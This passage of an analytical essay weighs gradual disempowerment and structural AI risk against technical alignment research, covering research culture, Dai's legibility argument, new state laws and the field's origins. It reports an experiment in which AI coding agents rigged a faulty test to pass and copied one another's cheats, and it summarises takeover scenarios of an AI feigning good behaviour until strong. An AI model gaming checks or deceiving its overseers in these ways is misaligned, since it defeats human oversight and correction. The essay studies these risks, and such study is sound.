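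Asking for a detailed scenario is reasonable, and detail can expose a weak step. A story about a ministry that replaces its staff has to explain who signs the contract, which officials object and why they lose. But scenarios are a poor substitute for experiments. One person who tried to write such a story put the chance of anything even roughly similar happening at 0.1%. Critics can always reject a particular story as unlikely, but that is little evidence against the thousands of other ways the same pressures might play out. Detail also makes big-picture arguments longer, and readers have limited time to evaluate them.

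### The streetlight effect

Critics could say that alignment researchers show the "streetlight effect", the tendency to look for answers where looking is easiest, when they choose problems because they give fast feedback. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described how whole disciplines come to favor problems they expect to be able to solve. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that most scientists work within a paradigm, roughly the set of achievements and methods their community shares. They spend their time on puzzles, meaning problems that have rules for an acceptable answer and, as far as anyone can tell, a solution. Kuhn noted that important problems often aren't puzzles in this sense,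 and gave curing cancer and designing a lasting peace as examples.

A paradigm can cut scientists off from "those socially important problems that are not reducible to the puzzle form". They lack the concepts and instruments to state such a problem, so they may dismiss it as another discipline's concern or as too difficult to be worth the time. This fits the reaction to gradual disempowerment quite well, since interpretability researchers, for example, have no instruments for studying a government ministry.

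But Kuhn also thought that concentrating on solvable problems was one reason science progresses so quickly, and that other problems could be a distraction. He gave an example of what happens when measurement comes before theory. In the 18th century, researchers used pan balances to measure electrical attraction and got results that were neither simple nor consistent, and few people paid attention to them. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb later succeeded partly because he used a theory to design his apparatus. People who want to track disempowerment with dozens of indicators could have the same problem as the earlier researchers, so conceptual work that seems vague may have to come first.

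A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, arguing that researchers can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and they would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. The commenter is right about Newton and Darwin, but we remember them because they succeeded. The argument gives us no way to tell in advance whether a researcher who can't explain how their work will be useful is making progress or is just confused.

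### Alignment has a similar problem

The DeepMind team accepts that it can rarely study its real goal directly, because future models will differ from today's in many ways. To show how a proxy can fail, it describes a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The team recommends regularly looking for ways a proxy might differ from the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's approach, objects that the essay does not explain how researchers would notice such a difference.

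Alignment methods are hardest to test on the systems that researchers fear most. They can't release a superintelligent AI in 100 copies of the world and count how often it takes over. If a method works on every model up to some level of ability and fails on the next, the first clear evidence of failure might be a takeover. Like the study of states, alignment research has only one world to observe, and the result may come too late.

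So both fields depend on proxies, but the proxies differ in quality. Sonnet 4.5 is a real AI system and resembles its successors in many ways. Researchers can copy it, change one thing and compare the results within hours. A simulated ministry of AI agents is just as easy to copy but much less like a real ministry. This difference justifies some preference for alignment research, but less so when that research relies on today's models to predict how a superintelligence would behave.

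### Could it be harmful to solve the clear problems?

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that a problem's clarity can be a reason not to work on it. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, until the problem seems solved. A problem is illegible if they find it obscure or can't see it at all, so they may go ahead without a solution.

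Solving the legible problems removes the reason to wait, which leaves less time to solve the others. Dai concluded that working on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, and that making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it. He also expected that problems illegible to leaders would be illegible to researchers and funders, who would neglect them.

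Suppose a legible problem will take five years to solve and an illegible one will take eight. A company that waits only for the legible problem to be solved will release its system after five years, with the illegible one still unsolved. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in three years, the company will release its system two years earlier, and people working on the illegible problem will have two fewer years before the release. But if the company plans to release its system after four years regardless, the extra researchers do some good, because the system is released with one unsolved problem instead of two.

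Much of the discussion was about which of these companies is more realistic. One commenter doubted that leaders would stop even for a legible problem. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok had begun calling itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that his argument would still apply to whichever safety problems do delay a release. The argument then remains valid, but if few problems would delay a release, it counts against much less alignment research.

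Dai also described Paul Christiano's counterargument that some illegible problems have legible prerequisites, so researchers might need to align current models to learn how to align much more capable ones. Others thought that problems might be legible because they are important. In that case, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to fruitless speculation, and some problems would be neglected for good reason. One commenter said that people had shifted towards the early stages of automated AI research because it is easier to judge whether an intervention would work there.

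One participant thought that gradual disempowerment was illegible and that safety researchers largely ignored it in favour of more legible problems. Another said it was legible to some groups and not to others, since some readers had found the argument obvious while others thought it would not matter once alignment was solved. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the related risk that AI will coordinate so well that economies of scale concentrate resources and power.

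Dai's argument is a good answer to anyone who treats vagueness as a sign that a problem doesn't matter, but it gives no reason to think a particular vague problem is real. It also fits structural risk imperfectly, because no single release decides whether a state still needs its citizens. Even so, his main recommendation makes sense here. Structural researchers would do well to turn parts of the problem into questions whose answers others can check, and some have started to.

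### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments on how AI agents influence one another. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, with agents in longer experiments counted once per round. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Agents were told not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An agent was counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one case.

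Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The series shows how quickly a researcher can follow up a surprise. A third of the team agents had cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid suspected the cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. Vaid fixed the design, sample size and predictions of each experiment before running it, so a wrong guess would have been visible.

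Later experiments tested remedies. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After acceptance, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Every network contained one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds. Researchers studying real states can't have this kind of control group.

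The experiments cover one important part of structural risk. The same model behaved very differently depending on what its teammates had done and what the system had accepted, so testing it alone would have missed the problem. The faulty check also acted a little like a bad institution, because it rewarded the wrong behaviour and led newcomers to treat that behaviour as normal. The experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues had already rated research on interacting agents as promising, and this study supports that rating.

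The harm is less clearly structural in Shah and colleagues' sense. When Vaid gave an accepted cheat to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A team of only such agents would probably have avoided the problem, which suggests that better alignment of each system could solve it. The experiment also involved nobody who could lose a job, a customer or a vote, and its agents were breaking their instructions, whereas gradual disempowerment could occur with agents that follow theirs.

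The results have limits even as a study of cheating. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem, so the habit did not always last.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., January 2026) studied real people instead of simulated teams. The researchers used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading them directly. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

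The researchers narrowed the subject to something they could measure. Privacy rules limited them to single conversations, so they asked whether a conversation could disempower a person in that particular situation. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. For example, someone who has an AI write every message to a romantic partner and sends the messages unchanged risks acting against their own values.

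Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though that is still up to 1,500 in the sample. The classifiers mostly detected the potential for harm, since a single conversation seldom shows what the person did next. A few did show this, for example when users told Claude they regretted sending a message it had written.

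Sharma and colleagues also sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, perhaps because the mix of users or topics had changed. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers train their models on people's ratings, so a model that learns to please users might also learn to disempower them. When the researchers tested a system that scores possible replies for use in training, it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. A developer could change that system and run the test again, so this problem has a proper feedback loop.

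The study's link to structural risk is indirect. The researchers expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their work no longer reflects the values of the people in them, more and more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people want. The study gives an early measure of whether the teams' work reflects those values, but it doesn't measure whether the teams win.

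The definition also excludes what Kulveit and colleagues fear most. A citizen who understands what the government is doing, knows what she values and votes accordingly counts as empowered, even if the government ignores her. Sharma and colleagues make this distinction deliberately, and describe gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural loss. A chatbot could get a perfect score on their test even if the same company's other products replaced the whole civil service.

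### Dividing the problem into parts

Researchers can also get feedback by studying a real market when something in it suddenly changes. Cui and colleagues could measure the small structural harm from AI-written cover letters because a company added one feature on a known date and gave only some workers access to it.

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, published a list of projects people could start immediately. They included finding indicators of lost influence, studying how aristocracies lost power without much bloodshed, simulating cultures of AI agents, and testing how well AI works together with people. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. He offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans or drafts sent to him, and at the last count he had received seven.

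This table divides the claim about states in the same way. Its suggestions and times are rough, but they show how much the parts differ.

| Part of the claim | Possible test | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents obey orders that human officials would refuse | Give agents improper orders in a simulated ministry | Days |
| An office can no longer work without AI | Hold a drill in which staff do the work themselves | Weeks |
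| The state needs fewer people | Count soldiers, police and tax officials, and track how much revenue comes from wages | A year or more |
| States that need people less serve them worse | Compare past and present states | Years, with no clean control group |
| Losses in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another and become permanent | Simulations and forecasts | Possibly too late |

The first three are concrete enough for an empirical researcher to work on, and the first is close to what alignment researchers already do. Together they could show that a state was becoming able to ignore its citizens, but not that it would do so.

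Researchers have fewer options for the last row. One proposal is to train language models only on text written before a certain date, such as 1950, and check how well they predict what happened next. Researchers could quickly discard methods that failed, but success in predicting the 20th century would not guarantee success in a world where AI does most of the work. Douglas also wants a formal theory of how a civilization and its members shape each other's goals, which he thinks is very important and very hard to develop. His best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned AI to work it out, though he sees no harm in trying earlier.

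## Do structural problems belong to policy rather than technical research?

Most of the work on structural problems probably belongs outside technical research, because it consists of changing laws, norms and institutions. But handing a problem to policymakers only helps if they act on it, and the new laws on advanced AI in California and New York don't cover structural harm. Some parts of the problem also need people who can build and test AI systems.

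### Google DeepMind's decision

Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan is the clearest official statement of this division of labour. Shah and colleagues gave two reasons for excluding structural risks from the plan. These risks are a much bigger category than the other kinds of risk, and each one often needs its own approach. They are also much harder for an AI developer to address, because they "often require new norms or institutions to shape powerful dynamics in the world".

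Neither reason implies that structural risks are small. By contrast, the team left out mistakes because it expects ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from them much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

The plan groups risks by the kind of remedy they need. A developer can assess misalignment by examining the model, but has to look at how people use the model to assess misuse or structural risk. The plan still covers misuse at length. A company can act against misuse by blocking a customer who asks for help with a weapon, but it can't prevent a structural problem such as an economy needing fewer workers.

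Shah and colleagues add that their research will still be useful to governments. Some rules are easy to check, such as one requiring a chatbot to say it is an AI. A regulator may also want a less exact rule, such as one that a financial assistant should never take advantage of a confused customer. If developers can train models towards any target they choose, regulators can require them to meet vague standards like this one.

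That would help, but someone still has to choose the standard, and it would apply to one model at a time. Thousands of financial assistants could each treat their customers fairly and still all advise selling on the same day.

In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) write that technical solutions are only half of the picture and that a coordinated international approach to governance is critical. An AI company has no authority to write tax law or a constitution, but it controls its own products and can decide whether an assistant puts its user's interests ahead of an advertiser's.

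### Comparative advantage

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, agrees that the main problems are institutional. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which reliably produces energy or destroys cities when its users want it to. The remaining danger of nuclear war comes from institutions, so better-engineered bombs would not remove it. Casper therefore wants the AI safety community to shift its focus to building government capacity, making AI companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

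One technical researcher replied that he broadly shared this view but worked on technical safety because that was his comparative advantage. He gave almost all his donations to AI governance. He thought, without much confidence, that most technical safety researchers around San Francisco were in a similar position.

Suppose that in a year an interpretability researcher could produce either ten useful experiments or four useful policy papers, and a political scientist either one experiment or three papers. The researcher is better at both jobs, but gives up two and a half experiments for each paper, while the political scientist gives up only a third of one. Because of this difference, which economists call comparative advantage, they will usually get more done together if the researcher runs experiments and the political scientist writes papers.

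The example assumes that the political scientist exists and wants the job. If nobody else is writing the papers, the researcher's four might be worth more than ten additional experiments in a crowded field. Comparative advantage is a good reason for most technical researchers to keep doing technical work, but it doesn't show whether enough people are working on structural risk.

Steven Byrnes, who also replied to Casper, objected to treating the two kinds of work as rivals. He compared the situation to a laboratory that studies potential pandemic viruses under weak precautions. One group should invent better containment and make it cheap and easy to use, a second should persuade laboratories to use it, and a third should argue against doing such dangerous research at all. Byrnes thought it would be silly to tell the first group to stop because some laboratories ignore good precautions. He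 also denied that alignment researchers think technical work is enough, since practically all those he could think of regularly discuss governance and races between companies. Casper answered that large parts of the community nevertheless act as if it were.

Personal interest matters too. Rohin Shah compared Critch's story of the production web with a similar one by Christiano. Critch's story put more emphasis on people's failure to coordinate, and Christiano's on the failure to align AI with what its users intend. Shah thought fixing either failure would make both stories implausible. He favoured alignment as a target for technical work but gave more weight to a researcher's own interest. If interest should decide which failure to work on, a technical researcher who is fascinated by institutions should probably study them.

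Other alignment researchers doubt that the proposed technical work would help much. Critch had recommended multi-agent reinforcement learning, but Carl Shulman was sceptical because AI systems can do this research themselves once they are smart and aligned with their owners, and because the more important coordination problems seem to arise earlier, between the people developing AI. Christiano expected reasonably aligned AI systems to coordinate much as humans do. He thought it was generally more valuable to study and improve how people and institutions already cooperate.

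Critch thought Christiano might be underestimating technical work, but he had not rated this field highly himself. In 2020 he scored it far below computational social choice for helpfulness. The doubts about one method are therefore weak evidence against technical work on structural problems in general.

### What do the new laws cover?

If structural problems belong to policy, we would expect laws about advanced AI to address them. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

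Both laws put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

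Most of these duties depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk, and the two laws use the same definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, an advanced model must also do one of three things:

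- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The table applies this definition to some hypothetical cases.

| Case | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A model gives expert help to someone who releases a nerve agent, and 60 people die | Yes |
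| A model escapes its developer's control and destroys $2 billion of property | Yes |
| Many firms' trading agents together cause a stock market crash | No, because lost share value doesn't count as property damage |
| Employers replace most of their workers with AI over five years | No, because there is no single incident |
| The federal government automates its offices and gradually stops responding to citizens | No, because there is no single incident, and lawful federal activity is exempt |

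California lawmakers chose the exemptions deliberately. An analysis for the State Assembly lists lost share value and lawful federal activity among those they added when they narrowed the bill.

The definition covers misuse and loss of control, which are roughly the two areas Google DeepMind kept in its research plan. So the company leaves structural risks to norms and institutions, and the laws written for companies like it don't cover those risks either.

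A few provisions do touch on structural problems. Every large developer has to publish a framework, so a company that discloses its safety measures has less reason to fear that its rivals won't. But each company sets its own thresholds and could set weak ones. New York also requires privately held developers to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them, which could help officials who worry about concentrated power.

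The scope of these laws could expand. From 2028, the New York office in charge of the RAISE Act must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the law. California's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations from 2027, but only about which models and developers the law should cover. It is not instructed to reconsider the definition of catastrophic risk.

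Governments have also long used competition law, taxes and labour law to deal with monopolies and unemployment, and some of the 489 governance and advocacy staff in the 2025 headcount work on structural risk. But Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists took gradual disempowerment seriously. One reader thought more economists would make little difference, because academic social science has almost no influence on governments' AI policies. Kulveit and colleagues also said that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, which leaves sympathetic legislators with little to put into a bill.

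### The shell game

In conversations about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit noticed that people answering his argument kept moving the job of protecting human influence from one part of society to another. He called this a "shell game", a term he borrowed from an essay about alignment research, where the hard part of a proposal always seems to be in some component that nobody is examining.

A typical conversation begins with the economy and lost wages. An economist might reply that the state can tax AI companies and share out the money.

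Why would a state that no longer needed its citizens keep providing for them? One of Kulveit's readers compared such a state to a country that has gold near its ports and so can fund itself without schools or hospitals. A political scientist might answer that democratic institutions and shared values will keep the government accountable.

But values come from culture, which AI would also change. Someone who studies culture might hope that the state will regulate the AI systems that produce it, or that people will pay for something better. Both hopes rely on institutions that were put in doubt earlier in the argument.

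Each reply is reasonable by itself, since states do regulate economies and culture does restrain states. But Kulveit argues that all three would weaken for the same reason: they would no longer need people. Each time someone passes the burden on, the last institution in the chain also has more to do. He found this pattern particularly common among specialists in one of these fields.

A common cause can make several protections much more likely to fail together. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance (an invented figure) of failing to protect people. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If one cause makes them fail together, the chance is 20%, which is 25 times higher. Three specialists who each rely on the other two could easily make the mistake of treating the failures as independent.

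Relying on another institution isn't always a mistake, because one of them may keep working. Another of Kulveit's readers asked why modern economies already support so many people who don't work. Part of the answer was that workers care about their relatives, even those who cost more than they contribute. This is a good reason to expect people to look after one another, but today the people who care also have jobs, votes and money. It is less clear that their concern would be enough if nearly everyone lost their economic value at once.

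Dividing the work between technical research and policy can leave no one responsible for structural problems, even when everyone acts reasonably. Technical researchers may assume that governance staff are studying structural harm, while legislators ask AI companies which dangers to write into law and hear mostly about misuse and misalignment.

### Can technical researchers ignore how people will use their work?

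In 2024 Critch argued against a strict division of labour. He thought many AI researchers wanted a subject that was certain to help humanity, so that they wouldn't have to worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He believed that no subject, including technical alignment and safety, is certain to help. Whether a technical advance makes people safer depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

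His example was obedience. An AI that does what its user intends can help that user build a dangerous AI, and programmers already use AI as a coding assistant. He still expected progress in alignment to bring powerful AI sooner, because companies use such progress almost immediately to release products and write software faster. But he didn't think faster progress was always bad, because if people invent human-level AI later, when far more computing power is available, its abilities might increase more abruptly.

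Critch said he had no simple test for telling good research from bad. He wanted technical staff to form a "social model", an explicit picture of how individuals, companies and governments would apply their ideas.

Readers raised several objections:

- One said that if an obedient AI destroys the world, alignment has succeeded and something else has gone wrong. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to misunderstand its instructions than to obey the wrong people can reasonably expect obedience research to help, even if it speeds up AI.
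- Another compared Critch's claim with the observation that ball bearings aren't perfect spheres. "Alignment research is good" could be a useful approximation even if it has exceptions.
- A third imagined an AI that studies human values as a scientist would and reaches the same answer wherever it starts. This reader granted that the idea needs strong assumptions, and that most alignment techniques could have quite different results in North Korea and North America.
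- A fourth thought that some technical work was overwhelmingly positive, such as alarming demonstrations and tests for dangerous capabilities, because it improves the culture of safety.

The first objection is the strongest. Research doesn't have to be safe in every possible world to be worth doing, and Critch's argument doesn't show that alignment research is harmful on average. But the objection also depends on an assumption about society, that the people who obtain obedient AI are mostly not the main danger. The case for alarming demonstrations likewise depends on people in charge seeing them and becoming more careful.

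The methods that DeepMind's team hopes to offer regulators are a good test of Critch's argument. A method for training a model to meet any vague standard can be used by a consumer agency that wants honesty towards customers or by a dictator who wants loyalty to the ruling party. A researcher who develops such a method should have some idea of who is likely to use it first, but doesn't need to become a political scientist.

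### Which parts need technical researchers?

Some structural problems have technical parts. *Gradual Disempowerment Concrete Research Projects*, a list Raymond Douglas published in 2025, includes several of these parts. Some require a technical researcher much more than others.

Douglas thinks many catastrophic risks would be much smaller if AI delegates could bargain with each other on people's behalf at almost no cost. Suppose a factory's pollution costs each of 10,000 households $30 a year, and a filter that stops it would cost $100,000 a year. Each household could pay $10 towards the filter and be $20 better off. But if negotiating takes $50 worth of each household's time, they won't bother. An AI delegate that costs each household ten cents could make the deal worthwhile.

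Each household would still be tempted to let the others pay, so the delegates would have to make promises that the rest could trust. It takes technical research to find out whether agents keep such promises, and whether other agents can trick or threaten them. Shulman's objection applies here, since later AI systems may design better bargaining methods, but people who use agents before then still need to know how those agents behave. Lawyers have to settle whether an agent's promise binds its owner. Bargaining also does little for someone with nothing to offer, and Douglas himself expects it to leave some of the risks in place.

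Greenblatt hopes individuals will have loyal AI representatives to advise them. Building these and testing them for hidden loyalties to the companies that made them is ordinary single-single alignment, which the field already has the people to do. But technical skill doesn't determine who gets a representative or how capable it is allowed to be. For example, a state might forbid citizens to have AI that could organize an effective protest.

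Critch's example of a technical tool for coordination was blockchain, which lets people write "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met. It was a technical invention that changed how people could cooperate, though he didn't think it would save the world. Engineers are essential when an agreement depends on checking something hidden, such as whether a rival country is training a forbidden AI system. Diplomats matter more than engineers when both sides can already see what the other is doing and neither wants to stop.

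Technical researchers can build models of society, but they need social scientists to tell them whether the simulated agents behave anything like people. Shah and colleagues mention Concordia, a tool for filling a simulated world with AI agents. Researchers could rerun a simulation under different rules to see which ones help the agents cooperate. Douglas wants such experiments to be much easier to run, and wants to know how well groups of AI agents escape from bad situations that no single agent can change. One of Kulveit's readers suggested drawing a diagram of how the economy, the state and culture affect one another, so that critics could point out missing connections.

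Douglas worries that developers are mostly building AI agents to replace people rather than to work with them. He suggests tests of how well a person and an AI perform together, which would give companies a score to improve. This is a job for technical researchers, and it isn't easy. Training an AI to ask a useful question is harder than training it to make users believe it has done what they wanted, and tests with human participants are expensive. A government could pay for such tests but would struggle to design them.

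Evaluating proposals to centralize AI development takes both technical and policy expertise. Douglas guesses that moving development into a single national laboratory would probably make misuse less likely and reduce racing, which would lower the risk of misalignment. It might also make a coup easier and leave citizens with less power over the state. An alignment researcher could judge the effect on misalignment and a political scientist the effect on citizens' power, but either alone might recommend the wrong policy.

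Even ordinary bureaucratic rules can raise technical questions. Douglas considers rules against gradual disempowerment basically doomed in the long term but crucial in the short term, provided people can find useful, practical barriers. Suppose a law requires a human official to approve every welfare decision an AI recommends. The official could comply by clicking "approve" 500 times a day. A technical researcher could slip deliberately wrong recommendations into a trial run and count how many the official catches.

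## How did the field's origins shape what it studies?

AI safety began with people who worried that a single machine would escape human control. Effective altruism later gave the field a way of ranking problems that tends to favour sudden, extreme and well-defined ones. Both influences make misalignment the natural subject for a technical researcher. Recruitment and a split from the social sciences have probably reinforced them. The texts and institutions are well documented, but their effect on anyone's choice of topic is mostly inferred. Several of the first writers on structural risk also came from inside the field.

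### One machine and one decisive moment

The worry that machines could dominate people is older than the field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the more efficient machines became, the closer people would come to being dominated by them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to shape the modern version of this worry. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* starts its history of AI safety with these two.

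In their picture, an AI can have almost any final goal. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Whatever the goal, the AI will do better at it if nobody switches it off and it controls more resources. An AI that understands this has reason to behave well while it is weak and to turn on people once it is strong enough to win. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, summarizes the argument sympathetically and adds that the ability to do AI research seems especially important, because an AI that has it could speed up its own development enormously.

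In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky sorted strategies against global risks by how many people had to cooperate. He thought strategies that needed everyone were unworkable and those that needed a majority could take decades. He saw more promise in what a small, talented and well-funded group could do by itself. Making the first very powerful AI friendly to people was one such strategy, provided that this AI would settle everyone's future.

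If events unfold that way, how states, companies and labour markets work matters mainly until the first powerful system exists. The problem to solve is what goals that system has. A loss of human influence spread over 30 years hardly fits this scenario, because the decisive moment would come first.

The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a research agenda for machine learning. Its five problems were avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), supervising AI on work people can't easily check, exploring safely, and coping with changed conditions. Roytburg and Miller link side effects to Bostrom's paperclips and reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deception. The paper's running example was a cleaning robot, and a researcher can study all five problems with one robot and one owner.

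Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also has a chapter on worlds with many powerful AI systems. One outcome it considers is a hugely productive society with nobody left to benefit from it, which is close to the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A reader of the founding texts could have gone on to study structural risk, but most later researchers worked on the case of a single machine.

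The habit also affects how people define the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They find it in tension with researchers' tendency to describe the field in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. Gradual disempowerment could fit either description. The cover letters on Freelancer.com fit only the simple one, so a researcher who used the narrower description would have no reason to study them, even though a small structural harm might teach them something about a large one.

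These origins don't make the original picture of a single powerful machine wrong. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for benzene's ring from a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accept the ring because of the evidence. The evidence for a single machine is mixed. Several companies now sell comparable systems, unlike in the world Yudkowsky imagined, but one company could still pull far ahead once AI does most AI research. The takeover argument also doesn't require a single machine, and Christiano's warning in November 2026 was about multiple AI systems.

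### Ranking causes

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. Its members often compare problems by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness and tractability. In one common version, the value of adding a person to a problem is the product of three quantities:

- the good done by solving 1% of the problem;
- the percentage of the problem solved by a 1% increase in resources;
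- the percentage by which one more person increases the resources.

The *pt/n* estimate used earlier to compare alignment with structural research is a simplified form of this product.

Roytburg and Miller think effective altruism heavily influenced AI safety by making existential risk a long-term moral priority. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, still uses the movement's vocabulary when it tells applicants that reducing risks from unaligned AI is one of the world's most "urgent and talent-constrained" problems.

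A slow harm can score low on scale because it looks repairable at every stage. If citizens lost 2% of their remaining influence over their government each year, no single year would look like a catastrophe, but after 50 years they would have about 36% of the influence they started with. Someone who gives most weight to extinction may not count the loss until it is too late to reverse.

The method also needs a list of separate problems. If competition between AI companies added two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe from each of five sources (misaligned AI, engineered diseases, cyberattacks, coups and war), and the risks didn't overlap, competition would be responsible for ten points. But a list with one row for each source would count two points under each source and none under competition. To fix this, someone would have to think of adding a row for competition.

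The ranking reasonably gives extinction extra weight because extinction is permanent. Structural work is neglected, which counts in its favour, so an effective altruist who applied the criteria mechanically would recommend it unless they rated structural problems as unlikely or intractable. The leaders surveyed at the Summit on Existential Security, many of them used to thinking in these terms, wanted more work on human takeover and slightly less on takeover by AI. The criteria can therefore favour structural work or count against it, and a lot depends on the estimates people use.

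### Is alignment ever finished?

In the 2025 online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, participants contrasted discrete and continuous pictures of alignment. In the discrete picture, researchers at some point establish that a system is aligned, and people can then delegate work to it, including the remaining work on society's problems. Engineers treat bridges roughly this way, certifying them and then opening them to traffic.

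On the continuous picture, alignment is never finished. How well a system serves people depends on the setting, which keeps changing, partly because of AI. This makes alignment more like supervising a bank, which inspectors don't declare safe for good because next year it will have new managers, customers and products.

Suppose a ministry adopts an AI in 2030 that handles benefit claims just as the minister intends. By 2035, the officials who could have questioned its decisions have retired, claimants use their own AI to write their claims, and the minister judges the system by reports it writes itself. Nobody has altered the model. Someone with the discrete picture would say the AI is still aligned and the ministry has a management problem, while someone with the continuous picture would say the arrangement has become less aligned with the public, and that this was what needed watching from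 the start.

The discrete picture fits well with the idea of a decisive moment. If the first superintelligence settles everything, there is a last day on which its goals can be corrected, and work on institutions can wait until after that day. Without such a moment, there is no particular day when alignment is done and structural work should begin. This fit suggests, but doesn't prove, that researchers hold the discrete picture because they read Bostrom.

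The idea of a threshold may also be roughly right. If aligned systems correct faults in their successors faster than new ones appear, as Davidson expects, then there is a threshold beyond which things get better by themselves. But a system that makes its successor perfectly obedient to a ministry doesn't change whom the ministry serves. So even if Davidson is right about the models, the continuous picture, which has no such threshold, may describe institutions better.

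### What did an outside study find?

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed, who trained in information studies, and four colleagues from Princeton published *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal *First Monday*. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

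Ahmed and her colleagues supported the claim by analysing four places where the community forms its ideas:

- web forums and career advice;
- forecasts about AI;
- AI safety research papers;
- prize competitions.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study as an ethnography and draws from it a warning about monoculture. People in a close network who share the same jargon and rely on one another's reputations may have too few outsiders to challenge what they all believe.

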